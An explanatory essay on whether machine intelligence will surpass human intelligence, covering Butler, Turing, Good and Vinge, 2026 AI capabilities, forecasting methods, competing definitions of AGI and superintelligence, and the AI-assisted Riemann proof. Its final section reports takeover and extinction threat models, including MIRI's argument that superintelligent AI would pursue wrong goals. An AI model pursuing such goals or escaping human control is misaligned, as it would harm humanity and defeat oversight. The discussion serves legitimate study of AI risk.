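# Will machine intelligence surpass biological intelligence? The question and the long-range forecasts it requires

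## The question and where it comes from

People were asking whether machine intelligence would surpass biological intelligence before the electronic computer existed. Machine intelligence here means the ability of artificial systems to solve problems, learn and plan, whether or not they are conscious. Biological intelligence is the same ability in living brains, for most purposes human ones, working alone or in groups. Philosophers, computer scientists and professional forecasters have given answers ranging from "within a few years" to "never".

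The wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) begins by pointing out that the future of humanity, taken literally, includes everything that will ever happen to anybody, which is too much for one paper. He narrows the topic by leaving out details, short-term ups and downs, and anything that affects only a small part of life. This leaves a few basic features of the human condition, and one can ask of each whether it will change or stay the same in the long run.

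People can reasonably disagree about which features are basic. Bostrom gives six questions that he thinks qualify by almost any standard:

- whether and when life from Earth will go extinct
- whether it will colonise the galaxy
- whether human biology will change so much that our descendants count as "posthuman"
- whether machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence
- whether population size will explode
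- whether quality of life will become radically better or worse

Machines are on the list, in short, because Bostrom thinks that what superintelligent machines do could settle humanity's future, including whether it has one.

By this standard most AI news is irrelevant, since which company has the best model next spring is not a fundamental question about humanity. Bostrom includes narrower matters, such as forecasting methods and projections for a particular technology, but only so far as they inform the fundamental questions. Nearly all the evidence on machine intelligence is of this narrower kind (test scores, surveys, trend lines), so one has to ask how relevant each piece is to the long run.

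Bostrom also restricts the discussion to scenarios that someone means literally and wants others to judge on their plausibility, which excludes stories told for entertainment or symbolism. This restriction matters here because the question began as something close to a joke.

### From Butler to Vinge

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, wrote a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the theory of evolution to machinery, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler argued that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than any animal or plant had developed. In his account, usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating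 our own successors", and that only the timing was in doubt.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. He ends the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. He later worked the piece into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. Butler noticed a weakness in his argument, which is that machines do not reproduce and people have to make them. He wavered on whether that would ever change, writing that people would always do this work and, a few lines later, that machines might develop reproductive organs. As long as people make all the improvements, human ability limits how fast machines get better.

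The mathematician Alan Turing applied the question to computers in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, summarises the talk as an account of how intelligent computers might learn and improve their own capabilities. Once machine thinking had started, Turing said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Learning fills part of the gap that Butler left, since a machine that learns does some of its own improving. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning Turing gave in 1951, that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than we do. Turing added that even if people kept the power to switch such machines off, they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species.

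The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, closed the rest of the gap. Muehlhauser traces Good's idea back to 1959, but the version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then needs only a few lines:

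1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. Good calls the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people *need* make. They might go on inventing for pleasure, but the machines would do it better. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition, which makes the argument sound like a promise. Bostrom's quotation of the passage stops just before it, as does the one in *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction to the subject by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute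 (MIRI), which studies the risks of such machines.

Good also responded to the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no sense in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only average human intelligence would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. They would therefore have reason to continue past human level.

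Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. The definition compares the machine with any single person, however clever, but large teams design real computers, so a machine could surpass every individual and still be worse at design than the industry that built it. Copying the machine would help close that gap. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay also from 2009, Bostrom points out that artificial minds are easy to copy and that each copy starts with everything its predecessor knew. He also sets out a more serious objection to step 4 on behalf of the sceptics. Designers make the easiest improvements first, and each later one may take more intelligence and labour than the last. The explosion happens only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Good's four lines cannot show that it does, because the answer depends on facts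 about engineering that nobody had in 1965.

The word "all" in the definition also matters because it includes designing machines, the ability needed to start the loop. A machine that proves theorems better than anyone but cannot design machines would not start it. But a machine could start the loop without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense if it were superhuman at designing machines and hopeless at everything else.

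The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would be a "singularity", a point past which our existing models of the world stop working. Vinge expected this within about thirty years, whereas Good had expected the machine before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge's main addition was to consider routes other than a single superhuman computer: large networks together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. These routes complicate the comparison between machine and biological intelligence. If a person wired to a computer outthinks everyone else, it is not obvious which kind of intelligence has surpassed the other, and if biologists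 improve the brain itself, machines have a higher level to pass.

### What AI can do in December 2026

No machine in December 2026 meets Good's definition, but AI now surpasses human experts at some of the activities it covers. Mathematics is the clearest case. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of a conjecture in complexity theory that had been open since 1979. People still set the agenda, supplied the first strategies and had to make sense of the results. In software, AI models complete tasks that take a skilled person days. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems,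 that the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. In the same update, METR found that models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. Similarly, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes it easy to train a model by rewarding correct ones, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Outside these fields, the effects are much smaller. Lee's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026) observes that lawyers, architects, salespeople and professors all use AI, yet it does not seem close to transforming their professions. Lee explains this by a problem familiar from robotics, where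 skills that a robot learns in simulation often fail to carry over to the real world.

### Whether machines can, whether they will, and when

People who argue about machines surpassing humans are often arguing about different questions. One is whether any machine can do this, given the laws of physics and what people are able to build. Another is whether it will happen, which also depends on whether people keep trying, choose to stop, or are stopped first by a catastrophe. The third is when it will happen.

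Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," and gave competition as the reason. Every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage, Vinge argued, that a country that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This is a claim about politics, so someone could accept everything Vinge wrote about computers and still reject it.

Turing distinguished more clearly between whether machines would surpass biological intelligence and when. According to *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), he called the prospect of such machines "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. The "if" leaves open whether it will happen, and the thousand years is a very cautious estimate of when. Butler was certain of the outcome but said only that it would take ages.

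Bostrom has a useful test for people who say that a technology of this kind will never come, which is to ask whether they would still say never if the deadline were 200 or 10,000 years away. Their answer shows whether they doubt that the technology is feasible or only disagree about how long it will take. Many people who doubt machine intelligence turn out to doubt only that it will arrive in the next few decades.

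None of the three questions has a definite answer until somebody defines "surpass". In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a 2015 Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Christof Koch saw no principle that would stop an AI from becoming more intelligent than any living person. But he called it an "embarrassing fact" that we do not understand what we mean by intelligence, and thought this made any predicted date very uncertain.

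### How to read a probability forecast

Serious answers to "will they?" and "when?" are usually given as probabilities. A probability here is a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. 0% means the forecaster is sure the event will not happen, and 100% means the forecaster is sure it will.

Suppose an engineer gives a new railway tunnel a 10% chance of opening by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2034 and 90% by the end of 2050. The median is 2034, the date by which the engineer thinks the tunnel is as likely as not to have opened. The spread is the time between the 10% and 90% dates, here twenty years. It is lopsided, as it often is for big projects, with four years before the median and sixteen after it. The last 10% covers every date after 2050 and the chance that the tunnel never opens.

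News reports tend to give only the median, which turns the engineer's "even odds by 2034" into "the tunnel will open in 2034". An opening in 2041 would still be well within the engineer's forecast.

Forecasts of machine intelligence can span a wide range of dates. MIRI's FAQ cites a 2011 Oxford conference where participants gave the dates by which they thought human-level machine intelligence would be 50% and 90% likely. The median answers were 2050 and 2150. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom declined to name a date and advised giving some real credence to arrival times of a couple of decades, many decades and centuries.

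The chance that the event never happens also affects the median. Take a forecaster who is 95% sure that machines can surpass humans, 90% sure that they will if they can, and who gives even odds of it happening by 2050 if it ever happens. The overall chance by 2050 is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.50 \approx 0.43$$

or 43%. So 2050 is this forecaster's median only on the assumption that the event happens at some point; without that assumption the median is later. A forecaster who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median date at all. Two people can therefore agree completely on the "if ever" part and publish very different medians.

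Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. One tunnel is little evidence of how well calibrated the engineer is. Over a hundred tunnels, a well-calibrated engineer should see about ten open by their 10% dates, about fifty by their medians and about ninety by their 90% dates. If only thirty have opened by their medians, the engineer is too optimistic. But an engineer who gives every tunnel the same wide spread, copied from the historical record, may be perfectly calibrated and still have no idea which tunnel will open first.

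Machines surpassing humans would be a single event, so no one can measure a forecaster's accuracy across many cases of it. The nearest substitute is the forecaster's record on smaller questions about AI, such as how AI systems will score on tests next year. That record is useful, but skill at predicting one year ahead may not carry over to predicting thirty years ahead.

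## What it would mean for machines to surpass human intelligence

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. So nobody can check the claim, and someone who puts AGI ten years away may be using a different definition rather than disagreeing with Huang.

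People who run surveys have to define the term more carefully. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Nearly every word of this definition reflects a choice that other researchers could make differently.

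### The choices in a definition

"Every task" is the widest scope possible. At the other extreme, pocket calculators surpassed everyone at arithmetic decades ago. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) therefore grades a system's performance, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", separately from its breadth, which is either narrow or general. Under this scheme, a calculator is superhuman and narrow. The scheme also includes autonomy, meaning how far a system works without supervision, as a further dimension.

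"Human workers" could mean average workers or the best ones, and the gap between them is enormous. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A machine at top-expert level in every field would already have no human equal, since no single person has that range. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* likens such a machine to a large collection of top experts combined. *From AGI to ASI* sets a higher standard for superintelligence, which must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time.

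"Unaided" rules out human help, but a model always runs inside other software that people wrote, which passes it the task and carries out its actions. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI agent in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goal, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. It is unclear whether the second score counts as unaided. A sensible rule would allow any software that people finish before the task starts and forbid human input after that, but few definitions are this detailed.

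"Better and more cheaply" sets requirements for quality and cost but not for speed. A machine that translates a contract in four seconds for two cents, but slightly worse than a good translator, would not count under HLMI, even though it surpasses the translator in speed and cost. Other definitions are more lenient on cost. The definition of AGI used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, allows a cost of up to five times that of the equivalent human labour, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

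If the threshold includes a cost limit, a machine can cross it by getting cheaper, without getting any smarter. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs a hundred times LEAP's limit would fall below it in a little over three years.

Grace and colleagues also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI would exist even if every country banned it or no employer wanted it. Some definitions instead use economic effects. METR gives the example of AI that generates $100 billion in profits. Profits depend on demand as well as ability, and a company could reach that figure by selling a mediocre assistant to a billion people.

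The last choice is whether physical work counts. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes an "employment test" from Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, which a machine passes by doing the jobs people are paid for, including nursing and plumbing. Most newer definitions leave out physical work, so a system without a body can meet them and still fail Nilsson's test.

### Seven thresholds compared

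Forecasters have used all the thresholds in the table below. HLMI and full automation of labour both come from Grace and colleagues, who exclude anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two other milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

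Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a much lower bar. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg's "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. He reserves "full AGI" for systems that cover the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Bostrom's superintelligence would exceed both.

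| Threshold | What the machine must do | Compared with | Cost and availability | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than the workers; need only be feasible | Included |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than the workers; need only be feasible | Included |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | At most five times the cost of human labour; on sale | Excluded |
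| SAR | AI research | The world's best human researchers, without AI | Cheap enough for a company to prefer it | Excluded |
| TED-AI | Virtually all tasks | Top human experts | No price limit in the short definition | Excluded in the testable version |
| Minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks most people typically perform | A typical person | None stated | Excluded |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Practically every cognitive task, by a wide margin | The best humans | None stated | Excluded |

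HLMI and full automation of labour should arrive at nearly the same time, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues say so too, and they cannot explain why their respondents' combined forecasts put the two about seventy years apart. If anything, full automation could come first, because people do many things that nobody pays them for.

Most of the other milestones can be reached separately. An AI company could have a SAR that is very bad at following a film. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* similarly argues that TED-AI probably requires more than automating AI research, because it requires fixing every weakness relative to humans, including in vision. A Minimal AGI might manage everyday tasks but be bad at research.

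TED-AI could exist for years without HLMI if robots remained clumsy. Either could exist without LEAP's AGI if the developer kept the system private, since LEAP requires AGI to be commercially available. Superintelligence does not guarantee HLMI either, because a machine that outthinks everyone but costs a million dollars an hour would put very few people out of work. Conversely, machines slightly better and cheaper than people at everything would meet HLMI without being superintelligent, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a wide margin.

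A short definition and its testable version can also set different standards. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the testable version of a TED-AI is a system that, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Read literally, this is easier to meet than the short definition, because a system could replace the people who now do a job without being better than the best person in the field. Anyone comparing two TED-AI forecasts needs to know which version the forecasters had in mind.

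### Whether intelligence is one quantity

None of these definitions requires a measure of a machine's overall intelligence. For people, IQ tests provide a rough one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, argue that such tests measure something real in humans but do not transfer to machines. Some include remembering digits and doing arithmetic, which are trivial for a computer. IQ also measures a person relative to a group, and machines would make a poor comparison group because their scores differ by orders of magnitude and change every year.

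They propose an absolute measure. It starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An environment here is anything that sends an agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions, such as a game or a market. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces $\mu$, and each extra bit halves the weight of that environment. The formula therefore adds up how well the agent does across all environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

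The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no computer can run. There is also no general method for calculating $K$. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the formula cannot score real systems directly and proposes an approximation. Another option is to restrict $E$ to a smaller class of environments, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) allows for, but the choice of class then strongly affects which agent scores highest. The formula also ignores the resources needed to run an agent, so a system that needs a power station can score the same as one that runs on a phone.

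The weights are a deeper problem. Suppose that there are only two environments, a board game and a negotiation. Agent A scores 0.9 at the game and 0.2 at the negotiation, and agent B scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the game takes 2 bits to describe and the negotiation takes 4, the weights are 1/4 and 1/16:

$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac{0.9}{4} + \tfrac{0.2}{16} \approx 0.24 \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \tfrac{0.5}{4} + \tfrac{0.8}{16} \approx 0.18$$

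A is more intelligent. But a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language where the negotiation takes 2 bits and the game takes 4, A scores about 0.11 and B about 0.23, so B is more intelligent, even though neither agent has changed. Switching languages can change the lengths only by a limited amount, but that is enough to reverse rankings like this one. Legg and Hutter recognise that how to weight performance in different areas is a fundamental problem, and they raise it first for people, since different cultures value different abilities.

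This supports a common objection that abilities form an uneven profile and there is no fact about which profile is higher. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes human cognition as many distinct abilities and bases its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test results. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In people the abilities tend to go together, which is why a single IQ number is informative. Machines lack this regularity. A hard drive can store an entire encyclopedia and do nothing else, whereas a person who could recite one would probably be good at other things as well. Even Genewein and colleagues, who use the universal measure as their theoretical background, expect the abilities of real systems to be jagged compared with human abilities.

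The objection holds for A and B, but not for every comparison. An agent C that scores 0.95 at the game and 0.85 at the negotiation beats both A and B at both tasks, so it ranks first whatever the weights are, and nobody has to choose a programming language. HLMI involves the same kind of comparison. If machines do every task better than people, they have surpassed people, whether intelligence is one quantity, seventy quantities or a confused idea. The only remaining problem is to define "better" for each task, which is easy for chess and hard for poetry.

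However, the reply works only once a machine leads at everything. Until then, whether AI has surpassed us overall depends on how much weight someone gives each ability. "Virtually all tasks" has the same problem, because it matters a lot which tasks are left over. A machine that does 95% of remote jobs might fail at the 5% that supervise the rest. For most purposes it would be better to ask about the ability that matters than to make an overall comparison. If the worry is an intelligence explosion, for example, that ability is AI research.

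### Chess engines

The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's engines are far stronger. Some people would still deny that this counts as machine intelligence surpassing human intelligence, because playing chess well turned out not to need much intelligence. Legg and Hutter observe that chess can largely be reduced to brute-force search.

That objection is about how the machine plays. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Morris and colleagues deliberately based their levels on what an AI can do instead of how it does it. By that standard, machines have surpassed humans at chess, however they play. People mistakenly expected a machine that could play chess as well as a grandmaster to have a grandmaster's other abilities too, because those abilities occur together in humans.

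### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether a machine surpassed mathematicians or helped one. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on it with Claude, released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Lean's own organisations endorsed the proof the next day.

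In an account that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge shares the credit with Claude. Alpöge chose to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simpler "toy" setting, and steered the work toward a similar situation for the real problem. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As an example, Alpöge cites Claude's suggestion about how long a certain chain of constructions should be, which Alpöge thought would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

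In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of AI hype, thinks current AI could not have solved the hypothesis alone. He argues that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed an exceptionally talented mathematician to guide the process for months. Alpöge and Claude also relied on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more wrote over several years. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue, an amazing feat that did not generalise to much else.

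There is some evidence for Marcus's view of the guidance. In August 2026, Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude was asked to work on the hypothesis, failed to resolve it, and found a new related result instead. The comparison with the later attempt is weak, since three months is a long time in AI and much else may have changed besides Alpöge's involvement. The Deep Blue comparison is only half right. Marcus is right that few fields have anything like Lean to check the answers, but Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use to write software.

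Cook goes further than Marcus. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, an article about Alpöge's earlier counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, Cook calls Claude "an inanimate tool in the hand of a mathematician", like a piece of chalk. That is hard to reconcile with what Alpöge wrote about the Riemann proof, because chalk cannot outpace the person using it.

If "unaided" is part of the threshold, the proof does not meet it. It does show that a mathematician with an AI could do what mathematicians without AI had failed to do for 167 years. (Mowshowitz mentions a separate 940-page attempt by Alessandro Masullo, which by Masullo's own account was far from ready.) The proof does not show how much worse the AI would have done with an average mathematician, or with none. To find out, someone would have to give the same model several open problems with different amounts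 of human help.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object instead to calling the result a proof. They point out that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then follow the argument and, in principle, check it without trusting anyone. They conclude that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs are not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, agrees that mathematicians want more than Lean code. He writes that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years because they "move only at biological speeds".

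De Toffoli and Duede are right that understanding is a large part of what mathematics is for. As part of a test for surpassing humans, though, their definition would limit a machine's score to what mathematicians can follow, because a proof counts only once people understand it. As the machine improved, more of its work would fail to count.

It seems better to treat proving a theorem and explaining it as two tasks. Alpöge and Claude had proved a theorem by November 2026, but the code came without a paper to explain it. HLMI covers every task, so it would require both.

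### A team of agents against an institution

So far the comparison has mostly been between one machine and one person, which may be the wrong comparison. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. If so, it would be more natural to compare it with a company, a ministry or a whole research field.

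The agents would have some advantages that no institution can match. Bostrom pointed out that they would be easy to copy, whereas a pharmaceutical company cannot make a thousand temporary copies of its best chemist. Genewein and colleagues note that copies could also share what they learn almost directly. But a thousand copies of one model may also share its blind spots, so their agreement on an answer could be little better evidence than the answer of a single copy.

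Institutions also have advantages other than intelligence, such as licences, laboratories and their customers' trust. If the agents lose to the pharmaceutical company because nobody lets them run a clinical trial, we learn little about which side is smarter. A fair contest would give both sides the same problem, budget, equipment and legal standing. Nobody is going to hold such a contest for the very high bar that Genewein and colleagues set, because it would mean putting tens of thousands of experts on a single problem for a decade. People would have to infer the result from smaller contests.

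### The human side can move too

People get more capable as their tools improve, so the standard for "better than humans" keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. To rule this out, they limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. LEAP fixes the comparison at how professionals performed in 2025, and SAR compares the machine with researchers who have no AI at all. The definition of HLMI sets no such baseline. If human workers use AI, a machine competing for their jobs has to outperform people who already have machines like it. This is no longer far-fetched. VentureBeat mentions a 16-year-old who solved open problems in combinatorics with an AI system run from her laptop.

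One could also use the moving target as the test. Genewein and colleagues consider calling a machine superintelligent once it does as well alone as with help from a large group of humans. Chess engines have probably reached this point, since a grandmaster who overrules one usually makes its play worse. In mathematics, Alpöge's account suggests that a person could still add a lot in November 2026. Genewein and colleagues decide against this definition, partly because it could be much harder to meet than their own and partly because people would still have to decide which results are worth having.

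Improving the brain itself, one of the routes Vinge considered, would also raise the level of intelligence that machines have to surpass. Genetic changes would take effect slowly, because a child needs twenty years or more to become a researcher. They would hardly affect a forecast for the 2030s, but they could matter if machines take a century to surpass humans.

A brain emulation, like Vinge's person wired to a computer, is hard to classify as either human or machine. It is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as the brain's owner does. It is a machine in the sense that people could copy it and speed it up like any other program. But its mind is a product of evolution, and it may remember a human childhood. Suppose that the first thing to outthink every living person is an emulated physicist running at a thousand times normal speed. An economist studying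 wages should count that as machines surpassing humans, because the emulation competes for work as any other software would. Someone who wants to know whether people will still be in charge might reasonably count the physicist as human.

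## Why the answer is fundamental to humanity's future

Bostrom calls the question fundamental without formally defining the word, but his six examples suggest that it refers to lasting features of the human condition on which many others depend. For instance, whether people live on one planet or thousands affects how many of them there can be and how easily one disaster could kill them all.

Machine intelligence is the least obvious item on the list. Extinction matters whatever else happens, but it matters that machines outthink us mainly because of what might follow. The argument that a great deal would follow has four premises:

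1. Humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence.
2. Machines that exceeded it could take over invention and strategy.
3. That would change the answers to Bostrom's other questions.
4. People could not undo some of those changes.

None of the four premises gives a date or a speed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that the usual claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. The premises need only the first view. The argument works as well if machines surpass humans in 2150, after a century of steady, unremarkable progress, as it does if they surpass humans in 2028.

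### Does human dominance rest on intelligence?

In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), the economist Noah Smith describes being bitten by his pet rabbit and notes that a tiger would have killed him. Yet people decide where tigers live. Smith concludes that once humans are no longer the smartest thing around, their destiny is mostly out of their control.

Raw intelligence cannot be the whole explanation, though. Bostrom dates our species to about 100,000 years ago and farming to about 10,000. For most of the time between, technology developed too slowly for anyone to notice. People presumably had much the same brains throughout, but the stock of knowledge they handed down grew. Bostrom counts this knowledge as technology, along with tractors and double-entry bookkeeping.

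The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) challenges the premise more directly in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, we would expect physicists to run the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make large numbers of people cooperate, and that training an AI to write excellent code does little to give it that authority or trust.

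The argument shifts between two definitions of intelligence. Under the first, the premise is nearly true by definition, but a machine's test scores do not show that it has surpassed anyone. Under the second, the scores are good evidence of intelligence but poor evidence of power.

Still, Patel's examples compare people with other people, who differ very little compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is only modestly correlated with a person's income but strongly correlated with how well a country does. Some of the causation probably runs the other way, since rich countries have better schools. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. So the premise is more plausible for groups than for individuals. Patel accepts the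 corresponding conclusion about machines and expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means.

### Could machines take over invention and strategy?

The invention half, which goes back to Good's "last invention", has become much easier to believe. Smith quotes Patel as saying that an AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow, in 88 hours. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

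Strategy is harder, because it offers few answers that a computer can check and the feedback may take years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeat their predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at two strategic tasks, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that extra computation soon stops helping in forecasting, unlike in chess. In their view, good teams with simple tools already get most of the available accuracy, and chance accounts for the rest.

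Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that humans evolved on the savanna, where they faced no pressure to become the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability is not fixed by biology. Forecasters have polls, statistics and now AI, they argued, and a fair comparison lets them use all three.

A team that gets most of its accuracy from its AI shows that people still add something, but perhaps very little. A machine could also take over the best teams' work without beating them. If it matched their accuracy at a hundredth of the price, a government could commission a forecast on every decision it makes, which is more than any human team could supply.

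AI's unreliability is a better reason to expect people to keep making the strategic decisions, at least for a while. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Such failures are harder to correct in war than in research, because a general cannot take back an attack the way a laboratory can throw away a bad design. Even machines that could make strategic decisions will not necessarily be used to make them, since, as Bostrom notes, people may obtain a capability and never use it.

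### What would happen to the other questions?

People argue most about extinction. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues at MIRI make the starkest case for expecting it. They argue that AI progress will not stop at human level, that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, and that these will very probably be the wrong goals. They therefore expect that building such a system with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. To support the first claim, they cite Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best.

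Other estimates are lower. Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reproduces a September 2026 post in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most cited scientists, giving 10% over twenty years as a reasonable number and elsewhere putting the risk above 50%. Nobody calculated these figures from data, but they are evidence that well-informed people think whether humanity goes extinct depends heavily on machine intelligence.

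On space settlement, Bostrom's shorter chapter of the same title describes "von Neumann probes", machines that travel to a planet, build a factory there and launch more probes. Bostrom expects machine intelligence and advanced nanotechnology to make this economical. A machine needs no air or food and can travel for centuries.

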